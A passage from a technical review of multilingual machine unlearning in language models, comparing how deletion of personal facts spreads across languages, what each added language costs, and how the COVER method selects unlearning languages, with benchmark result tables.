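| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
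| Retain-only reference | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting is incomplete for global requests, because the target scores higher in other languages than in the pivot. The averages don't support this when compared with the retain-only reference, which scored 0.21. All six methods pushed the target's average score below that in the other languages too. The conclusion does hold for particular language pairs. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the target still scored 0.52 in English, whereas unlearning in English left a score of only 0.01 in Bengali.

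For language-bound requests, the target score should have stayed near 0.81 in the other languages, but no method kept it above 0.18. Scores for facts about the neighbouring topic also fell. NPO and SimNPO preserved these facts in the pivot language, which the retain examples were written in, but the scores fell by more than half in other languages. A general test can miss such damage. After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, fell only from 81% to 79%, while its score for neighbouring facts in the pivot language fell from 0.83 to 0.08.

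Some of the apparent loss in other languages may come from answers given in the wrong language. Shao and colleagues used a judge for the runs with English as the pivot. For language-bound requests, it accepted 79% of answers about neighbouring topics in the other nine languages before unlearning, 74% after NPO and 77% after SimNPO. These drops are much smaller than the fall in ROUGE-L. But the ROUGE-L averages cover all ten pivots, and unlearning with English as the pivot may do less damage, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

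However, the judge's grades confirm the main finding. Correct answers about the target in the other nine languages fell from 85% to 11% with NPO and 17% with SimNPO. Forgetting spread from English to languages in which the model should have kept the facts, without destroying its knowledge of similar topics.

Each run of these methods used forget and retain examples only in the pivot language, so the loss did not penalize forgetting the target in the other nine languages. The natural way to penalize it would be to add the target's facts in those languages to the retain set. Until someone tries that, the results show only what the usual losses do by default, not whether forgetting can be confined to the pivot language. The experiment with language-specific remainders in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* suggests that it can be, at least to some extent.

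It is also unclear what perfect language-bound forgetting would look like. For a global request, the natural standard is a model that never saw the fact. A model retrained without only the English versions could still learn the fact from the other nine languages and express it in English, while leaving out all ten versions would remove the fact from every language. Shao and colleagues therefore offer no reference model for language-bound requests and describe them as a stress test, not as a standard for deletion. Language-bound forgetting would do little to protect privacy, since a user could ask in another language and translate the answer.

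### Some facts about a person, but not others

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 invented actors and directors, 200 in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, with 20 facts about each person. The facts include film roles and awards as well as home addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. In one split, the model must forget everything about some people. In the other, it must forget some facts about a person and keep the rest, as when an actor wants their phone number removed but not their filmography.

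Savelli and colleagues tested five methods on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. When the task was to forget whole people, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.2 on the forget set before unlearning, and the reference model trained only on the retain set scored 29.2. The reference model has no information about these people, but its made-up answers overlap with the correct ones because they repeat the name and phrasing of the question. Gradient difference lowered the score to 40.4, closing 44% of the gap, and training the model to refuse lowered it to 32.4, closing 84%.

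In the smaller model, forgetting selected facts was harder than forgetting whole people. A method that combines gradient ascent with copying the original model closed 82% of the gap for people and 31% for facts. This makes sense because two questions about the same actor share a name, so the name alone doesn't show which one the model should stop answering. The larger model did not show this pattern with gradient difference, which closed 47% of the gap for facts. The larger model's result for refusals on selected facts is unreliable because four of the five quality scores in that row are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, probably because of a copying error.

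An attacker could still detect what the larger model had been trained on. Savelli and colleagues measured how well an attack separates the forget set from data the model never saw, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The attack scored about 0.5 on the retain-only reference and between 0.81 and 0.90 after every method. Refusals also reveal the earlier training in the model's answers. When asked for the address of the invented German actor Siegrun Hettner-Ritter, the retain-only reference made up a different street in Berlin, while the model trained to refuse replied that it had no information.

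FAME covers five languages, but its results don't show whether forgetting spreads between them. Each person appears in only one language, as do the questions about them, and the published scores pool all five languages. The models may well be able to give an Italian actor's phone number in French, both before and after unlearning. Translating the test questions would be enough to find out. Phone numbers would work well for this test because they are the same in every language and nearly impossible to guess.

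## What each added language buys and costs

In experiments by Skow and colleagues, models that unlearned in English alone still revealed the whole fact in 55% of answers. Unlearning in the best three languages cut this to 20%, and unlearning in all six languages in which the models had learned the facts lowered it only a little more, to 14%. Each added language means more text to translate, but not necessarily a longer training run. The clearest harm was gibberish in answers about the forgotten people.

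### The translation bill

TOFU's 10% split has 400 question-answer pairs to forget and 3,600 to retain, and each language needs its own version of both sets. Six languages need 2,400 forget pairs and 21,600 retain pairs. All 174 language-script combinations need 69,600 forget pairs and 626,400 retain pairs.

The retain set makes up nine tenths of the total, but a developer can translate it once and reuse it for later deletion requests. Each request still needs a new forget set. The retain set can also be smaller. In their best settings, Choi and colleagues used only three or four retained sentences for each sentence to forget.

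At one minute per pair, a human reader would need almost seven hours to check the forget set in one language and 1,160 hours to check all 174 versions. Including different wordings would multiply the data again, because the 52,916 reworded versions of TOFU's English questions would become about 9.2 million in 174 languages and scripts.

Leaving a language out of unlearning saves only part of the cost of including it, because the developer still needs translated questions and answers to test whether the model has forgotten the facts in that language. A sample of the facts may be enough. Skow and colleagues test 100 facts per language when they decide whether to stop a run.

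### Training time

Each added language requires another training run if the developer unlearns the languages separately, or makes each pass through the data longer if all the translations go into a single run. With ten people to forget, μ²-Bench has 200 facts, or 800 pairs across its four training languages. At 16 pairs per update, one pass takes 50 updates, compared with 13 for a single language.

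LingTea avoids this growth by picking one language at random for each example, so each language gets fewer examples. The effect on forgetting varied by model. In the larger XGLM model, Choi and colleagues reduced memorization accuracy on the English forget sentences to 19.9% with all ten languages together and to 19.7% with English alone. For the low-resource languages, accuracy was 23.1% together and 18.9% separately. The larger BLOOM model forgot much less when the languages were unlearned in the same run.

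An unlearning run may not need every translation. When Skow and colleagues unlearned in all six languages, their nine models met the stopping rule after 75 to 125 updates with a batch size of 16. If the batch size counts forgetting examples, each run used 1,200 to 2,000 of them, fewer than the 2,400 in the translated forget set. Each fact then appeared three to five times on average, counting all its translations.

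Spreading a run's 2,000 forgetting examples over 174 languages and scripts would give each about 11 and use less than 3% of the translated forget set. A developer could therefore draw the examples first and translate only those. Nobody has shown that 11 examples each would be enough, and a run with so many languages might need many more updates.

Training time and compute are hard to compare across these papers. Choi and colleagues say LingTea is as time-efficient as unlearning in one language, but neither they nor Skow and colleagues report running times. Xiang and colleagues used four H100 GPUs, and Hwang and colleagues used a single A6000 for μ²-Bench, but without running times, this doesn't show how much compute each language adds. The number of updates needed with one, three and six languages would be a useful substitute, but Skow and colleagues give it only for six.

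### When the forget set grows

Choi and colleagues also tested LingTea on larger forget sets, using the larger BLOOM model and raising the number of FLORES sentences from 32 to as many as 128, or 1,280 items in ten languages. They call this a fortyfold increase, which is correct relative to 32 sentences in one language. But their smallest run already had 320 items, so the increase within the experiment was fourfold.

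Adding more sentences did not reduce memorization accuracy any further. Unlearning the sentences in successive groups made no significant difference, although earlier work found that it helped in monolingual models. Performance on other text stayed stable.

They suggest that adding languages makes the task harder because it multiplies the number of items. That is plausible, but the test varied the number of sentences and kept the languages the same. Ten translations of a sentence are also much more alike than ten unrelated sentences, so counting each translation as a separate item may overstate the difficulty. Comparing 128 sentences in ten languages with 1,280 different sentences in one language would show how much the languages themselves contribute.

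The tuning may partly explain the stable performance on other text. The chosen settings maximized forgetting while keeping perplexity on validation text close to its original level. Under that limit, a harder task will tend to result in weaker forgetting rather than greater damage to other text.

μ²-Bench has a similar limit on damage, and most methods forgot less there as the forget set grew. The table shows the percentage of forget questions that Qwen2.5 still answered correctly in the four Latin-script training languages.

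| Method | Two people to forget | Six people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 79.4 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Gradient difference | 47.5 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| NPO | 56.9 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| LingTea | 43.1 | 35.0 | 55.8 |

Forgetting declined as the number of people to forget grew, while the number of languages stayed the same. A developer who has to make a model forget many people may therefore be able to add fewer languages before the damage becomes unacceptable. LingTea handled the increase better than the other methods, but it also forgot the least with ten people.

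### What each language removes

To measure the benefit of adding languages, Skow and colleagues used the three models and three sets of six acquisition languages from their test of single pivots. They unlearned with SimNPO in every combination of one, two or three of the six.

For Tiny Aya and the language set with the most varied scripts, mean residual access in the held-out languages was 0.793 with one unlearning language, 0.570 with two and 0.383 with three. Each figure is an average over all combinations of that many languages, so it doesn't depend on choosing the languages well. The next table gives the range of these averages across the three language sets.

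| Unlearning languages | Held-out languages | Tiny Aya | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.719–0.840 | 0.778–0.871 | 0.845–0.875 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.398–0.600 | 0.479–0.728 | 0.530–0.701 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.174–0.387 | 0.305–0.366 | 0.282–0.516 | 0.36 |

The second and third languages each lowered the overall mean by about 0.23. All three models had the least access left in the Latin-script set, whether they unlearned in one, two or three languages. This fits the earlier evidence that forgetting spreads more easily within a script.

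The numbers in the table come from a single training order, which made using three languages look somewhat better than it was. Skow and colleagues repeated the three-language runs with five orders, and the average residual access was higher in all nine cases. The overall mean rose from 0.36 to 0.41. They did not repeat the full set of one- and two-language runs this way, so the benefit of the third language is uncertain.

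The held-out group also shrinks as languages move into the unlearning group, so the average over all six languages is more useful to a developer who cares about all of them. The stopping rule leaves residual access of about 0.05 in the unlearning languages. Based on that value and the means in the table, the average over all six falls from 1 before unlearning to about 0.69 with one language, 0.41 with two and 0.21 with three. Unlearning in all six would bring it to about 0.05. The first two languages lower the average by about 0.3 each, the third by 0.2, and the last three by about 0.05 each.

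The first language is valuable because its effect spreads to others. Unlearning in one language removes about 95% of the access in that language and an average of 18% in each of the other five. Together, those five losses are almost as large as the loss in the unlearning language. Each language the developer adds leaves fewer for the effect to spread to.

Comparisons between two particular choices can also mislead because the held-out group shrinks as languages are added to the forget set. In one run on the low-resource set, Llama kept an average of about 0.40 of its access across all six languages after unlearning in Arabic, Hindi and Nepali, and about 0.62 after unlearning in English alone. By the same estimate, it kept 0.746 and 0.737 in the held-out languages, which makes the two extra languages seem to have had no benefit.

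### Leakage, gibberish and retained facts

Skow and colleagues also used the models' written answers to compare unlearning in one, three and six languages. The results are averages over the same nine combinations of model and language set.

| Unlearning languages | Answers revealing the whole fact | Gibberish | Retain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
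| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Going from English to the best three languages lowered leakage by 35.7 points and raised gibberish by 9.8. Going from three to six lowered leakage by another 5.9 points and raised gibberish by 4.0. Leakage therefore fell by 3.6 points for each added point of gibberish in the first step and by 1.5 in the second.

The improvement from three languages to six is probably real, because the extra gibberish explains little of it. Assuming gibberish never reveals a whole fact, the share of readable answers that did was 57% with forgetting examples in English alone, 23% with three languages and 16% with all six.

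Retain damage hardly differed between one language and six. Skow and colleagues' claim that unlearning in all languages increases damage to retained facts holds only in comparison with the best three. They chose those three after running all 20 three-language combinations, with retain damage as one criterion, so the low value of 0.105 partly reflects the selection.

A developer who has not run all the combinations can expect a worse result than the middle row shows. On the set with the most varied scripts, three combinations picked at random leaked the whole fact in about 28% of answers and produced gibberish in only 5%, averaged over the three models. These figures cover one of the three language sets, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that the best three's lower leakage may have come with more gibberish.

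Skow and colleagues average retain damage over all six languages, so the similar results with one and six languages could come from different patterns. With English alone, the damage may fall mostly on the other five, especially if the retain examples were also only in English. With all six, the model has more to forget but may also get retain examples in every language. Measuring retain damage in each language would show whether these two effects cancel out.

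The stopping rule may contribute to the gibberish, as it may have in the runs with unequal weights. With more unlearning languages, a slow one is more likely to prolong the run. Dropping each language's forgetting examples as soon as that language meets the target would test this explanation.

The gibberish figures come only from questions about forgotten facts, so they don't show that the models became incoherent on other subjects. Even so, gibberish departs from the retain-only standard, and a user could infer from it that someone has tried to remove information about the person they asked about.

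Adding languages can also reduce answers in the wrong language, another kind of broken output. In the 2025 experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the average language-switching score was lower after unlearning in all five training languages than after unlearning in English alone. It fell from 79.14 out of 100 to 0.40 for Qwen2 and from 21.84 to 0.49 for Llama 3.1. The comparison of one, three and six languages has no figures for answers in the wrong language, so the rise in gibberish may overstate the total increase in broken answers.

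### Why general knowledge can look unharmed

On μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues found that general knowledge stayed about the same after unlearning in four languages. They measured it with TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, and averaged two scores for how well the answers match. The largest fall was from 23.1 to 21.3, and the score rose in several runs.

Stable TyDi QA scores are compatible with the gibberish that Skow and colleagues found, because TyDi QA contains no questions about the forgotten people. A model can answer ordinary questions as well as before and still produce nonsense when asked about a person it has unlearned. Hwang and colleagues also found answers that mixed languages, even though the general scores had barely changed.

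The two studies also stopped unlearning at different points. Skow and colleagues continued until the models had forgotten nearly everything in the unlearning languages. μ²-Bench set a limit on damage, which makes severe general damage less likely but also left much of the target knowledge in place. With ten people to forget, Gemma still answered at least 94% of the forget questions correctly in the training languages, regardless of the unlearning method.

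Hwang and colleagues also used smaller forget sets, with 40 to 200 facts compared with 400 in the TOFU experiment. Xiang and colleagues, who removed only 40 facts at a time, likewise found very small changes on the retain set. μ²-Bench always uses four unlearning languages, so its stable general scores don't show whether adding a fifth or sixth would be harmless. Finding out would require adding languages one at a time, bringing every run to the same degree of forgetting, and testing both general questions and questions about the forgotten people.

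## Choosing a few languages to cover the others

Unlearning in the best three of six languages worked almost as well as unlearning in all six, but Skow and colleagues found those three by trying all 20 combinations. Their method COVER (coverage-guided source selection for multilingual erasure) is meant to pick a good combination in advance. It needs harmless questions in every language, but examples to forget only in the languages it picks. On new TOFU facts, unlearning in the languages it picked left 7.8% to 27.3% less residual access in the other languages than the average combination did. On news documents translated by humans, the improvement was only 2.6% to 6.1%.

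### Too many combinations to try

A developer who can afford forgetting examples in $K$ languages wants the $K$ languages from which forgetting spreads best to the rest. With $K=3$, a list of 174 languages and scripts offers

$$\binom{174}{3}=\frac{174\times173\times172}{6}=862{,}924$$

combinations, and testing each one takes an unlearning run. Six languages offer only 20. But comparing those 20 runs takes forgetting examples in all six languages, and a developer who has those could simply unlearn in all six.

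A similar problem arises in ordinary cross-lingual training, where a model learns a task in one language and performs it in another. Trying every training language was impractical, so Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) ranked the candidates in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*. Their ranker, LangRank, learns from past training runs how to combine features such as word overlap, grammar and geographic distance. On four tasks, it scored between 29 and 65 out of 100 for how well its top three languages matched the true ranking, compared with 16 to 52 for the best single feature for each task.

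*Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) uses the model's internal representations instead. For each piece of a word in the target language, the method finds the most similar pieces in the candidate languages, then ranks the candidates by how many of these pieces they supply. Its rankings beat LangRank's in every main comparison.

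Both methods rank languages one at a time, which is not enough when training uses several together. *Analysis of Multi-Source Language Training in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2024) reports that performance varies greatly with the combination of languages, and that a poor combination can reduce it.

### Good alone, poor together

Skow and colleagues found the same when they compared unlearning in one, two and three of six acquisition languages. They tested nine cases, each pairing one model with one language set. English was the best single pivot in eight cases, but it was missing from three of the nine best triples and appeared in six of the nine worst. The worst single pivot appeared in six of the best triples and only one of the worst. For example, Japanese was the worst single pivot in the set with the most varied scripts, yet all three of the best triples in that set included it.

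One explanation is that forgetting spreads poorly both to and from some languages. If Japanese is one of them, unlearning in Japanese directly helps a lot. Adding Spanish to English may help less, because English already covers much of what Spanish would. These counts come from a single training order, so some of the best and worst triples could change in another run.

### How COVER scores a combination

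COVER starts with harmless questions from the retain set, translated into every language. It feeds them to the model without changing the model, and records the activations at the last token of each question in every decoder block. Let $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ be the cosine similarity between question $i$ in language $s$ and question $j$ in language $t$, averaged over the blocks. The margin of question $i$ is its similarity to its own translation minus its similarity to the closest wrong question:

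$$\delta_{s\to t}(i)=a_{s,t}(i,i)-\max_{j\ne i}a_{s,t}(i,j).$$

The margin from language $s$ to language $t$, written $M_{s\to t}$, is the average over all the questions. For TOFU, Skow and colleagues calculate it on two separate groups of 100 questions and average the results.

Suppose an English question about one author's birthplace has a similarity of 0.85 to its Hindi translation and 0.80 to a Hindi question about another author's birthplace. If no other Hindi question scores above 0.80, the margin is 0.05. The model represents the topic similarly in both languages, but its representations barely distinguish the two authors.

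The idea comes from *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (Zeng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which measured the similarity of sentences with the same meaning across languages and subtracted the average similarity of sentences with different meanings. If that average were 0.40 in the example, the result would be 0.45. Subtracting the similarity of the closest wrong match is a stricter test, and it suits TOFU because many of its questions differ in little but the author's name.

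Zeng and colleagues also found that the middle layers of BLOOM respond more to meaning, while the first and last layers respond more to the language itself. COVER averages over all the blocks, so the outer ones may make the margin less clear. Skow and colleagues don't report a version that uses only the middle blocks.

To score a set of unlearning languages $S$, the simpler version of COVER, called fixed coverage, takes the highest margin that any language in $S$ has to each held-out language. It then averages over the set of held-out languages $T$:

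$$F(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t}.$$

Once the margins are in a table, scoring a triple takes a few lookups, so a computer could score all 862,924 triples quickly. Filling the table for 174 languages and scripts would require the model to process 200 questions in each, or 34,800 in total. The developer could reuse the translated questions for later deletion requests.

### An example with four languages

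The margins in this table are invented. Each row is a possible unlearning language.

| From | To English | To Spanish | To Arabic | To Hindi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | n/a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 0.9 | n/a | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Arabic | 0.2 | 0.2 | n/a | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Hindi | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | n/a | 0.30 |

With $K=1$, Spanish scores highest and English comes next. If the developer unlearns in both, Arabic and Hindi are held out. The highest margin to Arabic is 0.3 and the highest to Hindi is 0.2, so the pair scores

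$$F=\frac{0.3+0.2}{2}=0.25.$$

If the developer chooses Spanish and Arabic instead, Spanish covers English with a margin of 0.9 and Arabic covers Hindi with 0.7:

$$F=\frac{0.9+0.7}{2}=0.80.$$

English and Spanish score well alone mainly because each covers the other, which no longer helps when both are in the set.

Three other pairs also score 0.80: English and Arabic, English and Hindi, and Spanish and Hindi. Fixed coverage ranks these pairs equally because it uses only the highest margin to each held-out language.

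### Learning from past unlearning runs

The learned version of COVER uses more of the table. It describes a set of languages by six numbers:

- the mean, minimum and standard deviation of the highest margins to the held-out languages
- the mean and minimum of all margins from the chosen languages to the held-out ones
- the average of the two highest margins to each held-out language, averaged over those languages

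These numbers can break ties. In the example, the lowest margin from a chosen language to a held-out one is 0.2 for Spanish and Arabic but 0.1 for Spanish and Hindi.

After standardizing the six numbers, COVER adds them up with learned weights to get a score. Skow and colleagues fit the weights by comparing pairs of sets from past runs. If set $S$ left less residual access than set $S'$, the pair adds a weighted multiple of

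$$\log\left(1+e^{F(S')-F(S)}\right)$$

to the loss, where $F$ is now the learned score. This term is small when the better set has a much higher score. They compare two sets only if the model, the six languages and the deletion request were the same, so that an easy request doesn't make a set look good.

The past results cover 20 triples in each of the nine cases, or 180 in all. Each result is an average over five training orders, so together they required 900 unlearning runs. A developer can reuse the learned weights without repeating those runs, but the weights have not been tested on a model family outside the three.

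### How stable the rankings are

Predicting the best triple makes sense only if the same triples do well across training orders. The next table shows mean residual access in the held-out languages over five orders. The last column is the median rank correlation between pairs of orders, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Language set | Model | Best triple | Average triple | Worst triple | Correlation |
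|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scripts | Tiny Aya | 31.4% | 41.4% | 54.2% | 0.85 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 33.6% | 41.9% | 52.9% | 0.81 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 53.7% | 62.3% | 0.66 |
| Low-resource | Tiny Aya | 28.9% | 39.9% | 59.0% | 0.88 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 34.3% | 48.6% | 65.9% | 0.89 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4% | 48.7% | 65.0% | 0.81 |
| Latin script | Tiny Aya | 20.4% | 25.0% | 30.1% | 0.45 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 28.0% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 0.41 |
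| | Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 34.7% | 47.4% | 0.20 |

The choice of triple clearly matters in the low-resource set, where the worst triple left about twice as much access as the best. In the Latin-script set, a triple that was good in one training order was often mediocre in another. Skow and colleagues point out that the triples in that set are harder to rank because they differ less. The median gap between two triples was 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points there, compared with 7.6 to 11.3 in the low-resource set.

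Testing each triple of languages in only one training order can be badly misleading. In one order, Arabic, Nepali and Swahili left Qwen with 8.1% of its access in the held-out languages, and English, German and Vietnamese left Llama with 9.3%. Over five orders, no triple in those two sets averaged below 34.3% for Qwen or 28.8% for Llama.

Skow and colleagues also checked whether rankings carry over to different facts. They made two new deletion requests, A and B, each with 400 TOFU question-answer pairs that they had not used to fit COVER. Rankings for Tiny Aya and Llama correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with those from other facts. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.93 on request A but 0.67 on request B, where only one of the top five triples was the same. They ran this test only on the low-resource set, which already had the most stable rankings.

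### New facts in the same languages

Requests A and B also served as the main test of COVER. The next table shows how many percentage points of residual access each selection method removed, compared with the average triple.

| Model and request | Residual access, average triple | COVER | Best triple from an earlier request | Best triple from trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39.2% | 10.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
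| Tiny Aya, B | 36.6% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, A | 49.9% | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen, B | 47.1% | 6.1 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama, A | 48.7% | 3.8 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama, B | 49.9% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

For the last column, Skow and colleagues ran all 20 triples in four training orders, picked the triple with the least residual access and measured it in a fifth order. Each choice therefore took 80 runs and required forgetting examples in all six languages. The best evidence for COVER is that it did about as well for Tiny Aya and Qwen without any trial runs on the new facts.

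Llama is the exception. On request A, reusing the best triple from an earlier request removed about three times as much as COVER did. The standard deviation of COVER's improvement across training orders was also 6.9 points, larger than the average improvement.

COVER removed 7.4 points on average over the six rows, and the earlier best triple removed 7.5. COVER is therefore useful to a developer who hasn't already searched through the triples for the same model and languages, but one who has may gain nothing by switching to it. Fixed coverage, which doesn't learn from past runs, removed 7.2 points on average. It chose the same triples as the learned version for Tiny Aya and Qwen, and came within 1.3 points of it on both Llama requests.

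Llama's weakness in these languages may partly explain its results. On the Belebele reading test, where guessing gives 25%, the original Llama model scored 30% in Hausa, 32% in Nepali and 37% in Swahili, while Tiny Aya scored 50%, 57% and 62%. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that rankings based on internal representations were less reliable for languages a model represents poorly. But COVER worked fairly well for Qwen, which scored only 28% in Hausa, so weakness in the languages can't be the whole explanation.

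### Stories, biographies and news

TOFU questions are short and similar, so Skow and colleagues also tested COVER on longer documents. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,387 stories and biographies.

In the LUME test, Qwen had to forget 173 groups of documents that Skow and colleagues had not used before. The average set of three languages left 40.8% of the access in the held-out languages. COVER chose English, Japanese and Russian, which left 32.1%, 21.3% less than the average. This set was the best of the 20 in both training runs. Reusing the best set from an earlier LUME request left 38.8%.

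Fixed coverage did poorly here. It chose Japanese, Spanish and Chinese, which left 39.3% and ranked seventh in one run and tenth in the other. LUME is thus the only test in which learning from past runs made a large difference, and it covers only one model and one deletion request. A random triple has a 5% chance of ranking first in a given run, and ranking first again in the second run adds little evidence if the rankings are stable.

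COVER's choice also damaged retained documents 1.3 points more than the average triple did, while fixed coverage's choice damaged them 3.2 points less. Some of COVER's extra forgetting may therefore have come from broader damage.

The gains were much smaller on the LORELEI news documents. When the prompt was the beginning of a document, COVER lowered residual access in the held-out languages by 4.6 points for Tiny Aya (6.1%) and 2.3 points for Qwen (2.6%). These figures imply that COVER's choice still left about 71% of the access in Tiny Aya and 87% in Qwen, compared with about 75% and 89% for the average triple. With prompts from the middle of a document, the reductions were 1.5 and 0.8 points.

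Even these gains came with worse retention. When the models continued documents they should have kept, the overlap with the original text was 5.6 points lower for Tiny Aya and 1.8 points lower for Qwen than with the average triple. Forgetting may spread less across languages for news than for TOFU because a model can continue a memorized story from its exact wording, which differs in every language. The answer to a TOFU question depends more on a single fact.

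### What the models still wrote

Lower residual access matters to the person concerned only if the model reveals less. Skow and colleagues therefore judged the models' written answers to TOFU questions in all six languages of the set with the most varied scripts. They compared COVER with three random triples and with the three languages that had done best alone. The table shows the percentage of answers that revealed the whole fact.

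| Model | Random triples | Three strongest single languages | COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 29.4 | 29.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen | 27.3 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama | 28.5 | 32.4 | 25.7 |

With COVER, about a quarter of the answers still revealed the whole fact, and about half revealed at least part of it. A developer who needs the information gone can't rely on any of these triples.

Finding the three strongest single languages takes 18 trial runs per model, since Skow and colleagues tested each of the six languages in three training orders. For Llama, those three languages did worse than the random triples, much as English and Spanish did in the invented example. COVER produced 0.3 to 2.2 points more gibberish than the strongest single languages in all three models, which is too little to explain its lower leakage for Tiny Aya and Llama.

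The tie for Qwen is surprising. When Skow and colleagues ran all 20 triples once, the three strongest single languages, English, Spanish and Chinese, had left more residual access in the held-out languages than any other triple. Yet the model's answers revealed no more after unlearning in those three than after unlearning in COVER's choice of English, Arabic and Japanese. As in μ²-Bench, the likelihood of the expected answer was an imperfect guide to what the model wrote.

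### Would a simpler rule do as well?

In the language set with the most varied scripts, only English and Spanish share an alphabet. Both appeared in the worst triple for each of the three models in the single-order search, and in every triple that Skow and colleagues assembled from the strongest single languages. A developer could have avoided all of these triples by not picking two languages with the same alphabet.

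*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes linguistic distance as a widely used basis for choosing training languages. This method requires neither trial runs nor access to the model. In the 2024 study of multi-language training, sets chosen using a database of language features were among the better combinations. Skow and colleagues don't compare COVER with a rule based on script or linguistic distance, so it is unclear how much the model's activations improve the choice of languages.

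Such a rule would be less useful for the Latin-script set, because all its languages share an alphabet. COVER might do better there, but the low agreement between training orders would make any advantage hard to measure. The tests on new deletion requests did not include that set.

### From six languages to 174

In the TOFU and LUME tests, three unlearning languages had to cover three others. On the full list of 174, three would have to cover 171. Averaging over that many languages would hide gaps, because reducing the highest margin to one of them from 0.7 to 0 would lower the fixed-coverage score by only 0.004. These gaps matter because someone trying to recover a fact needs only one language in which it survives. The learned version also uses the lowest margin, which should help, though its weights come from sets with only three held-out languages.

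The best choice may also depend on the training loss. All the selection experiments used SimNPO, and Japanese was the worst single language with that loss. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* found that English and Japanese spread forgetting furthest, reducing scores to nearly zero in all ten languages. Unlearning in Arabic left an average score of 0.22 in the other languages. Gradient ascent also erased most of the facts the model should have kept, so much of that spread was probably general damage to the model. Repeating the selection tests with RMU or gradient difference, with each run stopped at the same level of forgetting, would show whether the same triples still do well.

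The choice of languages might matter less in larger models. Zeng and colleagues found that BLOOM's representations of sentences with the same meaning became more alike across languages as the model grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. If forgetting follows these shared representations, it may spread further in models larger than those Skow and colleagues used, which had three to four billion parameters.
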